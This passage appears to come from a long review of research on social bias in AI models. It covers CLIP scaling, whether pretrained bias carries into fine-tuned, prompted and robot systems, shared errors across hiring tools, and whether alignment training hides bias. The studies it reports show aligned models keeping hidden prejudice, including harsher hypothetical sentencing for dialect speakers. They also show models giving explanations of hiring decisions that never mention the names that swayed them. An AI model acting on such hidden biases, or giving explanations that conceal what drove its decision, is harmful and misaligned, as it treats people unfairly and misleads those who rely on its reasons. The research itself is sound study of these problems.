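| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 99.5 → 79.6 | 98.1 → 51.0 | 89.3 → 33.3 | 88.9 → 9.6 |
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 89.0 → 49.5 | 84.1 → 38.5 | 62.6 → 26.9 | 41.8 → 9.6 |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 12.4 → 77.4 | 1.9 → 71.2 | 8.1 → 61.3 | 0 → 28.9 |

With more training data, the smaller models applied the "criminal" label less often, while the larger one applied it much more often. An earlier audit by Birhane and colleagues had found only an increase, with the average "criminal" score for Black men's faces rising from 0.22 to 0.65.

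In the larger design, the probability of "criminal" for Black men rose by 63 points, but the probability of "suspicious person" fell by 65. One insulting label mostly replaced another, so it is hard to say that the model became more biased. The smaller designs improved in one way, since they labeled more of the faces "human being". But in ViT-B-32, the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 points to 46, because the label declined much faster for white men.

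The choice of labels probably affects all these results. People rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", and plain portraits in identical T-shirts look a little like police photographs. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a synonym for "human being" or a different sentence around the label could reverse the findings. The larger dataset was also filtered less strictly, and training details such as batch size may have affected the results.

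In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tried to separate the effects of model size, corpus size and data source by comparing OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models on two photo collections. They measured skew as the difference between two groups' rates divided by the lower rate. If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of white men as criminals, the skew between those groups is 0.5. For race, they averaged the skew over the pairs of groups.

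Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that a larger LAION corpus increases bias, but their figures are mixed. Expanding the corpus from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs increased the skew in 14 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 10. On one collection, the extra data raised racial skew in crime labels from 2.76 to 4.02 for the larger model but lowered it from 1.64 to 1.30 for the smaller one. This ratio can also exaggerate small differences, since rates of 5% and 1% give a skew of 4.

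The same study names the data source as the main influence on bias. Replacing OpenAI's data with the same amount of LAION data made a large difference, but not always in the same direction. On that collection, gender skew in crime labels rose from 0.23 to 2.18 for the larger model and fell from 1.19 to 0.45 for the smaller one. These results are good evidence that the source matters, but they don't show that either source is fairer.

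Ghate and colleagues' tests of 131 CLIP models, a much larger sample, support the focus on composition. The choice of dataset had a significant effect on bias, but the number of image-caption pairs and the size of the model did not. This contradicts an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models, in which models trained on larger datasets tended to have less gender bias. The effect of dataset size is hard to separate from other differences between families of datasets because each family comes in only a limited range of sizes.

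Dataset size may matter more for subtle biases. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) tested whether 43 CLIP models judge faces as people do. Only the models trained on the largest dataset had learned human-like impressions of traits that a face can't show, such as trustworthiness. Models were also more likely to learn an impression if people widely shared it. Wolfe (2024), in *Quantitative and Organizational Approaches to Epistemic Risk in Generative and General-Purpose AI*, calls this a catch-22 because the scale that makes models more accurate also leads them to learn new biases.

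The same ability to learn rare patterns can benefit people whom smaller datasets neglect. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models at Google DeepMind on 100 billion examples. Results on many common Western-centred tests had largely stopped improving at that size, but the models improved more on tests of cultural diversity and also got better in languages with little text online. A bigger corpus can therefore help a model recognise a Nigerian wedding without changing how likely it is to assume that an engineer is a man.

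## Does the bias carry over when a pretrained model is adapted to a new task?

Bias transfer occurs when a system built on a pretrained model inherits the model's bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, that stereotypes learned in pretraining lead to harmful behaviour after the model is fine-tuned for a task. If the hypothesis is right, a few developers could prevent much of the harm by correcting their models once; otherwise, every company that adapts a model has to look for bias in its own data. Researchers have found evidence for and against the hypothesis, largely because they adapted their models in different ways.

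### Biographies and toxic comments

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model from Facebook, to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. They compared how often it recognised surgeons whose biographies had used "he" with how often it recognised those whose biographies had used "she". They also fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, using nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and checked how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned groups such as gay people or Muslims.

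Before fine-tuning, they altered the bias in the pretrained model. One method takes the list of numbers *h* that the model assigns to a text and subtracts the part that distinguishes male from female language:

*h*′ = *h* − γ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*h* · *v*<sub>*j*</sub>) *v*<sub>*j*</sub>.

The *v*<sub>*j*</sub> are the directions in which male and female language differ most, and γ sets how much to subtract. The subtraction weakened the pretrained model's links between pronouns and jobs, but after fine-tuning the system was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as it was to recognise a female one.

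The team also replaced all the pretrained weights with random numbers, removing everything the model had learned from the web. The pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64. The typical bias fell a little without pretraining, but the bias against comments containing the word "gay" did not.

The fine-tuning data explained much more of the difference between women's and men's recognition rates than pretrained bias did. When the share of female biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher. Reducing pretrained bias by as much as the debiasing method had for nurses changed that ratio by only 0.5%.

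Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data by removing biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, but the pretrained model's bias stayed almost the same. Deleting mentions of particular groups from the Wikipedia comments seemed to help only when the model had no pretraining. They point out that such counts are a crude summary of a dataset's bias. Balancing the numbers doesn't change what the biographies say, so a word like "mother" still reveals the writer's sex.

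The biographies came from Common Crawl, so they probably contain many of the same stereotypes as RoBERTa's pretraining text. If so, the model can relearn a stereotype during fine-tuning even after it has been removed from the pretrained model. The experiment therefore shows that correcting the pretrained model isn't enough when the fine-tuning data is large and biased, but not what happens when that data is clean.

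### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a pretrained model's bias can persist even when the data for the new task is free of it. The researchers added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained a model on the altered dataset, so the model learned to associate the square with dogs. They then fine-tuned it on other image datasets that didn't contain the square. When they added the square to test pictures, the fine-tuned model misclassified some that it had classified correctly without it.

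A simplified classifier shows how this can happen. It multiplies each feature in a picture *x* by a weight in *w*, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability σ(*w* · *x*). If the correct answer is *y*, which is 0 or 1, each training step changes the weights in proportion to

(*y* − σ(*w* · *x*)) *x*.

A feature that is absent from a picture has a value of zero in *x*, so training on that picture doesn't change its weight. If pretraining gave the yellow square a weight of 3, it will still be 3 after a million pictures without a square. In a large network, many features share the same weights, so fine-tuning may weaken the link by accident, but the new pictures contain no evidence against it.

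The result also depends on how much of the model the developer retrains. Developers often freeze most of a pretrained model, keeping its numbers fixed, and train only the last layer. Salman and colleagues found that the yellow square caused more errors in models adapted this way than in models with every layer trained. When they trained every layer, the other network designs they tried were more resistant to the square than their main one.

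They also tried to correct the link by adding yellow squares at random to fine-tuning pictures from every category, so that the square no longer predicted the category. This worked when every layer could change, but removed only part of the bias when most layers were frozen. The number of squares in the pretraining data had no clear effect on how much of the bias carried over.

Real data is unlikely to contain yellow squares, so the team also tested more natural links. One model learned from pictures in which dogs, but not cats, appeared with people. After fine-tuning on 970 pictures of cats and dogs without people, it still reacted strongly to a person in the picture. Another model learned to tell old faces from young ones in a collection where men made up 80% of the old faces and women 80% of the young ones. It still tended to judge men as old after the team retrained its last layer on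 a balanced set.

Ordinary ImageNet models have similar links that nobody planted, such as one between yellow circles and tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one of these models on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures of animals and vehicles but no tennis ball category. Adding a yellow circle to the test pictures still pushed the model's answers towards one category, even when fine-tuning could change every layer. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 didn't show this shift.

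### How much new data corrects a bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, trained every layer and looked for the point where new data overrides a bias. They pretrained one model to tell men from women, which made it very sensitive to gender, and three others on less gendered tasks such as spotting hats. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to detect a single feature, and measured how much more often it wrongly detected that feature in one gender than the other.

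For seven of the 11 features, the gender-trained model ended up no more biased than the most biased of the other three models. The exceptions were earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Pretraining mattered more when the feature was closely tied to gender in the fine-tuning data, when gender was easier to see than the feature, and when there were few examples. The choice of pretrained model stopped affecting bias at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

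Changing the mix of fine-tuning examples can reduce bias even when there are few of them. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the fine-tuning set. A system built on MoCo, a widely used pretrained image model, wrongly reported eye bags far more often in men than in women. Wang and Russakovsky then raised women's share while keeping the set's size and the test pictures the same.

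| Women's share of the eye-bag examples | Error rate for women minus error rate for men | Performance (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.46 | 0.88 |
| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person with eye bags than to a random person without them, so guessing would give 0.5. The change to 30% cut the bias by about 40% without a measurable loss of performance. A developer who can't collect new photographs can reweight the existing ones, but this helped less, reducing the gap at 30% only from −0.45 to −0.34.

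The same approach helps with things missing from the pretraining data. Photographs from richer countries dominate ImageNet, and a model pretrained on it does badly on household objects from poorer homes. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned such a model on 128 pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a more geographically diverse collection. It recognised 8.4% of Dollar Street's objects, compared with 13.1% for a model pretrained on more diverse photographs. When they raised Dollar Street's share to 20%, or about 13 more of its pictures, the ImageNet model recognised 21.7%. That is still poor, but it shows that a few well-chosen pictures can matter more than the choice of pretrained model.

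Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. This can't be the full explanation, since the links with people and tennis balls persisted even when every layer could change. Nothing in the fine-tuning images for those experiments contradicted the links, whereas a dataset of faces nearly always contains both men and women, so it can include counterexamples.

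### CLIP inside a larger system

Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP as their image encoder. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether a more biased CLIP leads to a more biased system. They connected each of ten public CLIP models, similar in accuracy but different in bias, to the same language model, Phi-3. They kept both models frozen and trained only a small connector between them, using 558,000 captioned pictures and further sets of questions and answers.

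They compared several measures of gender, skin tone and ethnicity bias before and after this training. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06). But with only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Ramos and colleagues think the connector removes the differences between the CLIP models. It learns to convert each model's output into a form that Phi-3 can use, and since Phi-3 never changes, the converted outputs end up alike. The average similarity between the models' internal representations rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after.

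The experiment can detect only the effect of differences between CLIP models. If all ten link women with kitchens equally strongly, all ten finished systems could inherit this link and the correlation would still be zero, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that bias from pretraining is "largely irrelevant" to the finished system. A single figure can also be a poor summary of a model's bias. The CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on a whole photo collection was the most biased of 29 on pictures containing guitars.

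Some products use CLIP without a connector. An image search tool, for example, can directly compare the numbers CLIP produces for pictures and words, and Ghate and colleagues found that CLIP's biases affect its search results.

### Adapting a model by instructions alone

Most people who adapt a language model today do it by writing a prompt that describes the task, sometimes with a few worked examples, rather than by training the model. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) at Apple studied this kind of adaptation in two Llama 3 models, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person in one of two occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They did this first by letting the model continue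 the text, then by giving it instructions and multiple-choice options.

The biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher with up to 100 examples in the prompt, even when the examples contradicted the stereotypes. On a separate set of questions, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but lower for religion (0.69) and nationality (0.42).

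These correlations show that the same occupations stay biased in the same direction, but not that the bias stays as strong. With simple instructions, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% in Llama 3 70B and from 37% to 28% in Llama 3 8B. A high correlation is also less surprising here than after fine-tuning, because both tests use the same weights and sentences.

Prompts written to remove bias had mixed results. Asking Llama 3 8B to explain possible stereotypes and then answer again raised its bias slightly, to 29%. Replacing the people in the question with neutral placeholders before asking the real question cut its bias to 6%. Adding an invented counter-stereotype, such as "most flutists are men", cut it to 9% and reversed its direction for some occupations. No method worked for every model, and Falcon's correlation stayed at 0.87 or higher even with the two most successful methods.

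Sivakumar and colleagues don't claim to show what causes the bias. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) offers some evidence from an intervention. Weight changes found to reduce bias in the base versions of Llama and Mistral also reduced it strongly when applied to the instruction-trained versions. This suggests that instruction training left the relevant parts of the models largely unchanged.

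### When bias carries over

The results are consistent with each other if fine-tuning removes a learned link only when the training can change the part of the model that holds the link and the new examples contradict it often enough.

Suppose an animal shelter builds an app to tell cats from dogs by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a few thousand photographs of strays. The pretrained model treats grass as a sign of a dog, but the shelter photographs all its animals indoors on concrete. Because the photographs contain no grass, even thousands of them may not remove the link between grass and dogs. The app could work perfectly in tests at the shelter and then fail on a picture of a cat in a garden. A few hundred photographs of cats and dogs on grass would probably correct this, provided the developer lets every layer of the model change. The correction would take more photographs if the task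 were to tell apart two similar breeds, because grass is easier to detect than the shape of an ear.

If the shelter's own photographs show dogs on grass and cats indoors, the app will learn to link dogs with grass and cats with indoors, whatever the pretrained model contained. This is close to what Steed and colleagues studied, and it explains why correcting the pretrained model did so little. If the developer adapts the model with a prompt instead, there is no further training, so every link stays in the model and the developer can only try to find words that keep it from affecting the answer.

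These experiments mostly cover simple biases, such as a link between a job and a pronoun. Wang and Russakovsky warn that stereotypes in how a model portrays people may carry over differently.

### A robot that sorts faces

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested a published program for controlling a robot arm. The program contained a frozen copy of CLIP and was itself trained on ten tasks, such as packing objects into boxes. By the reasoning above, such a system should keep CLIP's associations about people.

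Hundt and colleagues ran 1.3 million simulated trials using 62 commands. In each trial, the robot saw two blocks, each showing a different person's face, and received a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". Nothing in a passport-style photograph shows whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so they counted doing nothing as a success. The robot succeeded in only 33% of trials.

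The robot packed blocks with men's faces about 50% of the time and those with women's faces about 40%. It chose Black men about 10% more often for the word "criminal" than for the neutral word "person". It chose Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor", and Black and Latina women more often for "homemaker". It was less likely to choose women, whatever their group, for "doctor".

Of the 28 differences between pairs of groups, 27 were statistically significant. But with so many trials, even a gap of one percentage point can be significant, and the largest was about 12 points. The team also had no version of the robot without CLIP for comparison. CLIP is still the most likely source of the bias, since training on packing household objects is unlikely to teach a program about criminals or homemakers. OpenAI had stated in its documentation for CLIP that any deployed use was out of scope.

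### Politics and content moderation

Bias can also carry over from text that contains no open prejudice. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued RoBERTa's pretraining on either left-leaning or right-leaning text from news or Reddit, after filtering out likely hate speech. They scored the resulting models on a political questionnaire whose social scale runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small.

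The team then fine-tuned each version on the same examples of hate speech. Overall performance hardly differed, but performance by target group did.

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
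| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues also report that the right-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against men and white people, but this result is less consistent, since the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts had the worst score for hate speech against men.

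Left-leaning versions were also stricter with false news stories from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from left-leaning outlets such as CNN, while right-leaning versions did the reverse.

Most of the differences for hate speech are only one to three points, which fits Steed and colleagues' finding that a large fine-tuning set has more influence than pretraining. Every version here was fine-tuned on the same data, so the differences must come from the pretraining text. On a platform that checks millions of posts a day, a two-point difference could affect thousands of people.

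### Diagnosis from medical scans

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases. The researchers gave each case eight versions that differed only in the patient's stated race and sex, and collected 123,552 answers. With a basic prompt, they found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups. When they asked the models to reason step by step, they found none, although overall accuracy was about the same.

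In ten cases, accuracy was significantly lower for one of the four racial groups, and in four of those the group was Black patients. An even split would give them two or three, so this is weak evidence that they fare worse than other groups. The study can't show whether the differences came from web data or later training, but it does show that the wording of a prompt can matter more in a real task than the WinoBias results suggest.

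*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* cites earlier chest X-ray systems that missed disease more often in Black patients, which can delay their treatment.

### Why different products can make the same mistakes

Suppose ten employers each use a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the tools make their mistakes independently, all ten will reject about one qualified applicant in ten million (0.2<sup>10</sup>). If they make the same mistakes, all ten will reject the same one in five. Each tool's error rate is 20% either way, so an employer who tests only its own tool wouldn't notice that the mistakes are shared.

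Researchers call the widespread use of the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "component sharing hypothesis", which is that tools built on the same pretrained model or the same data are more likely to reject the same people. The experiments on fine-tuning suggest that two companies that write prompts for the same model will share nearly all of its biases, while two that retrain every layer on large and different datasets will share fewer.

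Buying models from different developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to agree even when they are wrong. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which studies hiring, suggests that training data may be one reason, since most leading models learn from large public sources such as Common Crawl. It also cites evidence that training on human feedback makes models' answers more alike. A shared component may also cancel out variety elsewhere in a system, since Ramos and colleagues found that ten different CLIP models became nearly interchangeable once they fed into the same language model.

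Real job applications provide some evidence. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications from 3 million people to employers using algorithms from the same vendor. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm disadvantaged Black applicants under US employment discrimination standards. For Asian applicants, the figure was about 15%.

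Ten independent employers would also all reject some people because they lack the qualifications, so the 4% doesn't measure the harm from shared mistakes. Algorithms from one vendor also don't necessarily share a pretrained model.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that some people are rejected everywhere. They find a different objection stronger, that a single algorithm uses less information than several different ones, though they don't consider it decisive. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that started much of this debate. That paper showed that a shared algorithm can leave employers worse off overall even if it is the best choice for each of them.

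The moderation experiment supports this objection. When Feng and colleagues combined the versions of RoBERTa with different political leanings, the combination scored 90.2 on one hate-speech test, compared with 88.8 for the best single version. On false news, it scored 90.9, against 88.6. All the versions started from the same pretrained model, so a modest difference in later training was enough for some of their mistakes to cancel out.

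## Does alignment training remove the bias or hide it?

Alignment training is further training that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and avoid harmful or prejudiced answers. It might weaken the associations the model learned from web data, or only teach the model to keep them out of some answers. It might also overcorrect, so that the model favours groups that the web data disfavours. Researchers have found evidence for each of these outcomes, sometimes in the same model.

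### How feedback changes the answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people compare answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with a high predicted score, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. If this training works perfectly, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

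*p*(answer) × exp(*r* / β),

where *p* is its probability before this training, *r* is its score, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a user asks a model which of two people in a text, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful, and the text doesn't include the answer. In this invented example, the pretrained model might name the older person 50% of the time, name the younger one 20% of the time, and answer "can't tell" the other 30%. If raters prefer "can't tell", so that *r*/β is 3 for this answer and 0 for the others, training raises its probability from 30% to about 90%. The model now rarely names anyone, but it is still 2.5 times as likely to name the older person as the younger one. If a user insists on a name, and the ratings never covered such requests, the model will name the older person 71% of the time, as it would have before training.

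Real training is less tidy than this, because a neural network generalises from the questions it was trained on to similar ones. Caution about age in one kind of question may therefore spread to others, and researchers have to measure how far it spreads.

### Low scores on a standard test

The best evidence that alignment training works comes from tests such as BBQ, the multiple-choice test in which "unknown" is the right answer when the text doesn't settle the question. One question is about a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club. A second version of the text adds that the younger one couldn't remember some members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the correct answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives results for four models.

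| Model | Correct when the text doesn't settle it | Correct when the text does | Bias when the text doesn't settle it | Bias when the text does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | 0.55% | 1.77% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 0.10% | −1.84% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | 0.02% | −2.00% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | 0.03% | −0.91% |

A positive bias score means a model's errors lean towards stereotypes, and a negative score means they lean away. All the scores are close to zero.

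A model could get every ambiguous question right by always answering "unknown", so the questions with a clear answer are a necessary check. Mythos 5.1 gets about one in ten of these wrong. Anthropic explains the negative score by saying that the model is slightly more likely to answer "unknown" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype. Its caution therefore sometimes leads it to answer "unknown" even though the text gives the answer. BBQ dates from 2021, so newer models may have seen its questions during training.

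Scores for finished models don't show how much alignment training contributed. For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without alignment training favoured the group that "we" referred to and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the aligned models did.

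### Associations in models that pass the tests

A nearly perfect BBQ score doesn't prove that a model's biased associations are gone. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 answered 98% of the ambiguous BBQ questions correctly. They then asked GPT-4 and seven other aligned models to sort words into two groups, and scored the results from −1 to 1, with 0 for no bias. In one trial, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1. In another, it assigned five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy", a score of 0.43. Across the eight models, they found 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested for.

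To test whether such associations affect decisions, the researchers had each model invent profiles of two people and divide two tasks or jobs between them. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary job and the white candidate for an executive job. It also tended to have the wife lead a workshop on weddings and the husband lead one on management. The models declined to answer in about 20% of the decision tests but never in the word-sorting test.

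The bias was weaker in decisions than in word sorting, and the decisions were designed to bring it out. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Bai, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a drawing competition between a Black and a white preschooler, in which the model has to decide who draws "painful" and who draws "joyful". The results show that the associations can influence a choice when nothing else does, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, where few people would ask a chatbot such a question.

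### "Black" as a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. When they asked the model whether it agreed with openly stated stereotypes about Black people, the share of biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1% after training. But when the model had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the share of biased matches rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no bias. The words "black" and "white" are also colours, which complicates these results.

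When names such as DeShawn and Jake made race clear, only 38.5% of the aligned model's matches were biased against Black people, so it leaned in the opposite direction. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the share was 93.6%, almost the same as when the prompt left their meaning ambiguous. The aligned model therefore seems to treat an ambiguous "black" as a colour.

To check this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues copied the numbers that the model computes for "black" or "white" into a new question, which asked whether a hidden word refers to race or colour. Their score was

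*B* = Δ*P*(colour) − Δ*P*(race),

where Δ*P* is how much the copying raised the probability of each answer. It was 0.188 for the aligned model and −0.022 for the version without alignment training. For names, the aligned model scored −0.345, so it can represent race when the context is clear.

Their explanation is that alignment training makes the model cautious about race only when it detects that race is involved. They tested this by replacing the model's internal representations of "black" and "white" with representations from a prompt that was plainly about race. Biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports the explanation but is still well above 50%.

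Some of the 91.4% may reflect colour symbolism, as in "black moods" and "white lies", more than prejudice against Black people. The results for names fit this reading. Alignment training may therefore have increased racial bias by less than the paper's headline figures suggest.

### Dialect

A test that never uses the word "black" avoids this problem. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models tweets in African American English or Standardized American English and asked them to predict what the writer was like, without mentioning race. One pair of tweets began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

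When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant". When they were shown only text in African American English, the adjectives they linked most strongly with its writers were all negative, such as "lazy". Across the models, the jobs most strongly linked with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard, while the least linked included professor and economist.

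The researchers also tested the models on hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used the standard variety. When the defendant had already been found guilty of murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with the standard variety. These results are weak evidence of how a legal product would behave, because no court would decide a case on a tweet and the averages include old models such as GPT-2. But they show that dialect alone can change a model's decision. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

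Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5 to see what the feedback had changed. Other volunteers had rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Average rating of the strongest associations | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

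The small change in the second row could be due to chance. Feedback seems to have improved what the model says openly but left its dialect prejudice unchanged, though the two models may also differ in other ways. This is probably because developers know about open racism and use filters and ratings to remove it, whereas common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If raters never see the dialect prejudice, the score *r* does not penalize it.

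### Workers whose gender isn't visible

When describing a picture, a model may avoid mentioning gender until someone asks it to guess. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) used more than 800 generated pictures of workers in 15 occupations who were seen from behind, covered by equipment or drawn without a face. When the researchers asked four open vision-language models what the person was doing, three almost never mentioned gender, while LLaVA sometimes did and usually assumed a man. The researchers then asked the models to guess whether the worker was male or female.

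| Occupation | Women's share of US workers | "Male" guesses, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88–98% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

The models seem to default to "male" for a worker unless there is strong evidence otherwise. If they had chosen the more likely gender for each job, they would have labeled every hairdresser a woman. When one model had to explain its guess about a florist, its explanation mentioned that flower shops are typically associated with women, but its guess was still "male".

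Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked for gender associations inside the models. They translated the numbers for each patch of a picture into the form the model uses for words, found the 20 closest words in a list of male and female terms, and subtracted the male share from the female share. The score for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle of the network and then fell sharply near the output, while the score for firefighters leaned male throughout.

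Alignment training probably didn't create this pattern. The version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder form of the same late drop. The researchers conclude that pretraining established the pattern and alignment strengthened it, but they compared only one pair of models.

The pictures could also have contributed. A person discarded those with visible signs of gender, but the image generator may have given many of the workers slightly masculine builds. Real photographs of nurses and construction workers produced similar results, which makes this explanation less likely for those two jobs.

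People seldom force a model to guess, and the researchers describe the question as a probe rather than a realistic use. They are more concerned about companies that use a model's internal numbers directly, for example to search or rank pictures. Those uses bypass the written answer, where the model has learned to output "person".

### When the bias reverses

Hiring tests have produced a different result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview applicants based on real CVs from people in information technology. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the models chose applicants from each group for interviews at nearly the same rate.

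The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, taken from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B went from 2 to 11 points. Asking the three commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

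Whenever a clear bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Meta's description includes phrases about people from all backgrounds, but deleting them made little difference. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. In one test, changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

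Karvonen and Marks cite JobFair, a 2024 test that also found bias against male applicants, and a large 2025 study in which race and gender made a difference of only 1 to 2%. In their own tests, the direction of the bias is consistent, but its size depends on the prompt.

A reversed bias suggests that the web corpus isn't the only source of a model's preferences. GloVe linked European American names with pleasant words more strongly than it did African American names, and employers in the CV field experiment also preferred applicants with European American names. A model that only reproduced these patterns would favour white applicants.

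Alignment training is a plausible cause, because nothing in its formula makes it stop at equality. Suppose a pretrained model chooses the white applicant in 55% of otherwise equal cases. Training would produce an even split only if *r*/β were exactly 0.20 higher for choosing the Black applicant. If raters object strongly to decisions that harm Black applicants and hardly notice those that harm white ones, the difference might be 0.5, and the model would choose the Black applicant 57% of the time.

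The hiring tests didn't include versions of the models without alignment training, so they can't show whether that training caused the overcorrection. The instruction not to discriminate could have caused some of it. Web text also includes many arguments for hiring people from under-represented groups, so the pretraining data may have contributed too.

These results can also be consistent with those of Bai and colleagues, whose models gave Black candidates the lower-status jobs, because the tests measured different decisions. A model can recommend Black applicants for interviews more often than white ones and still choose the white applicant as the executive when it has to divide two jobs between a Black and a white applicant. An applicant might also gain from a name and lose from a dialect, since the two cues had opposite effects in separate studies.

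### Changing the model from the inside

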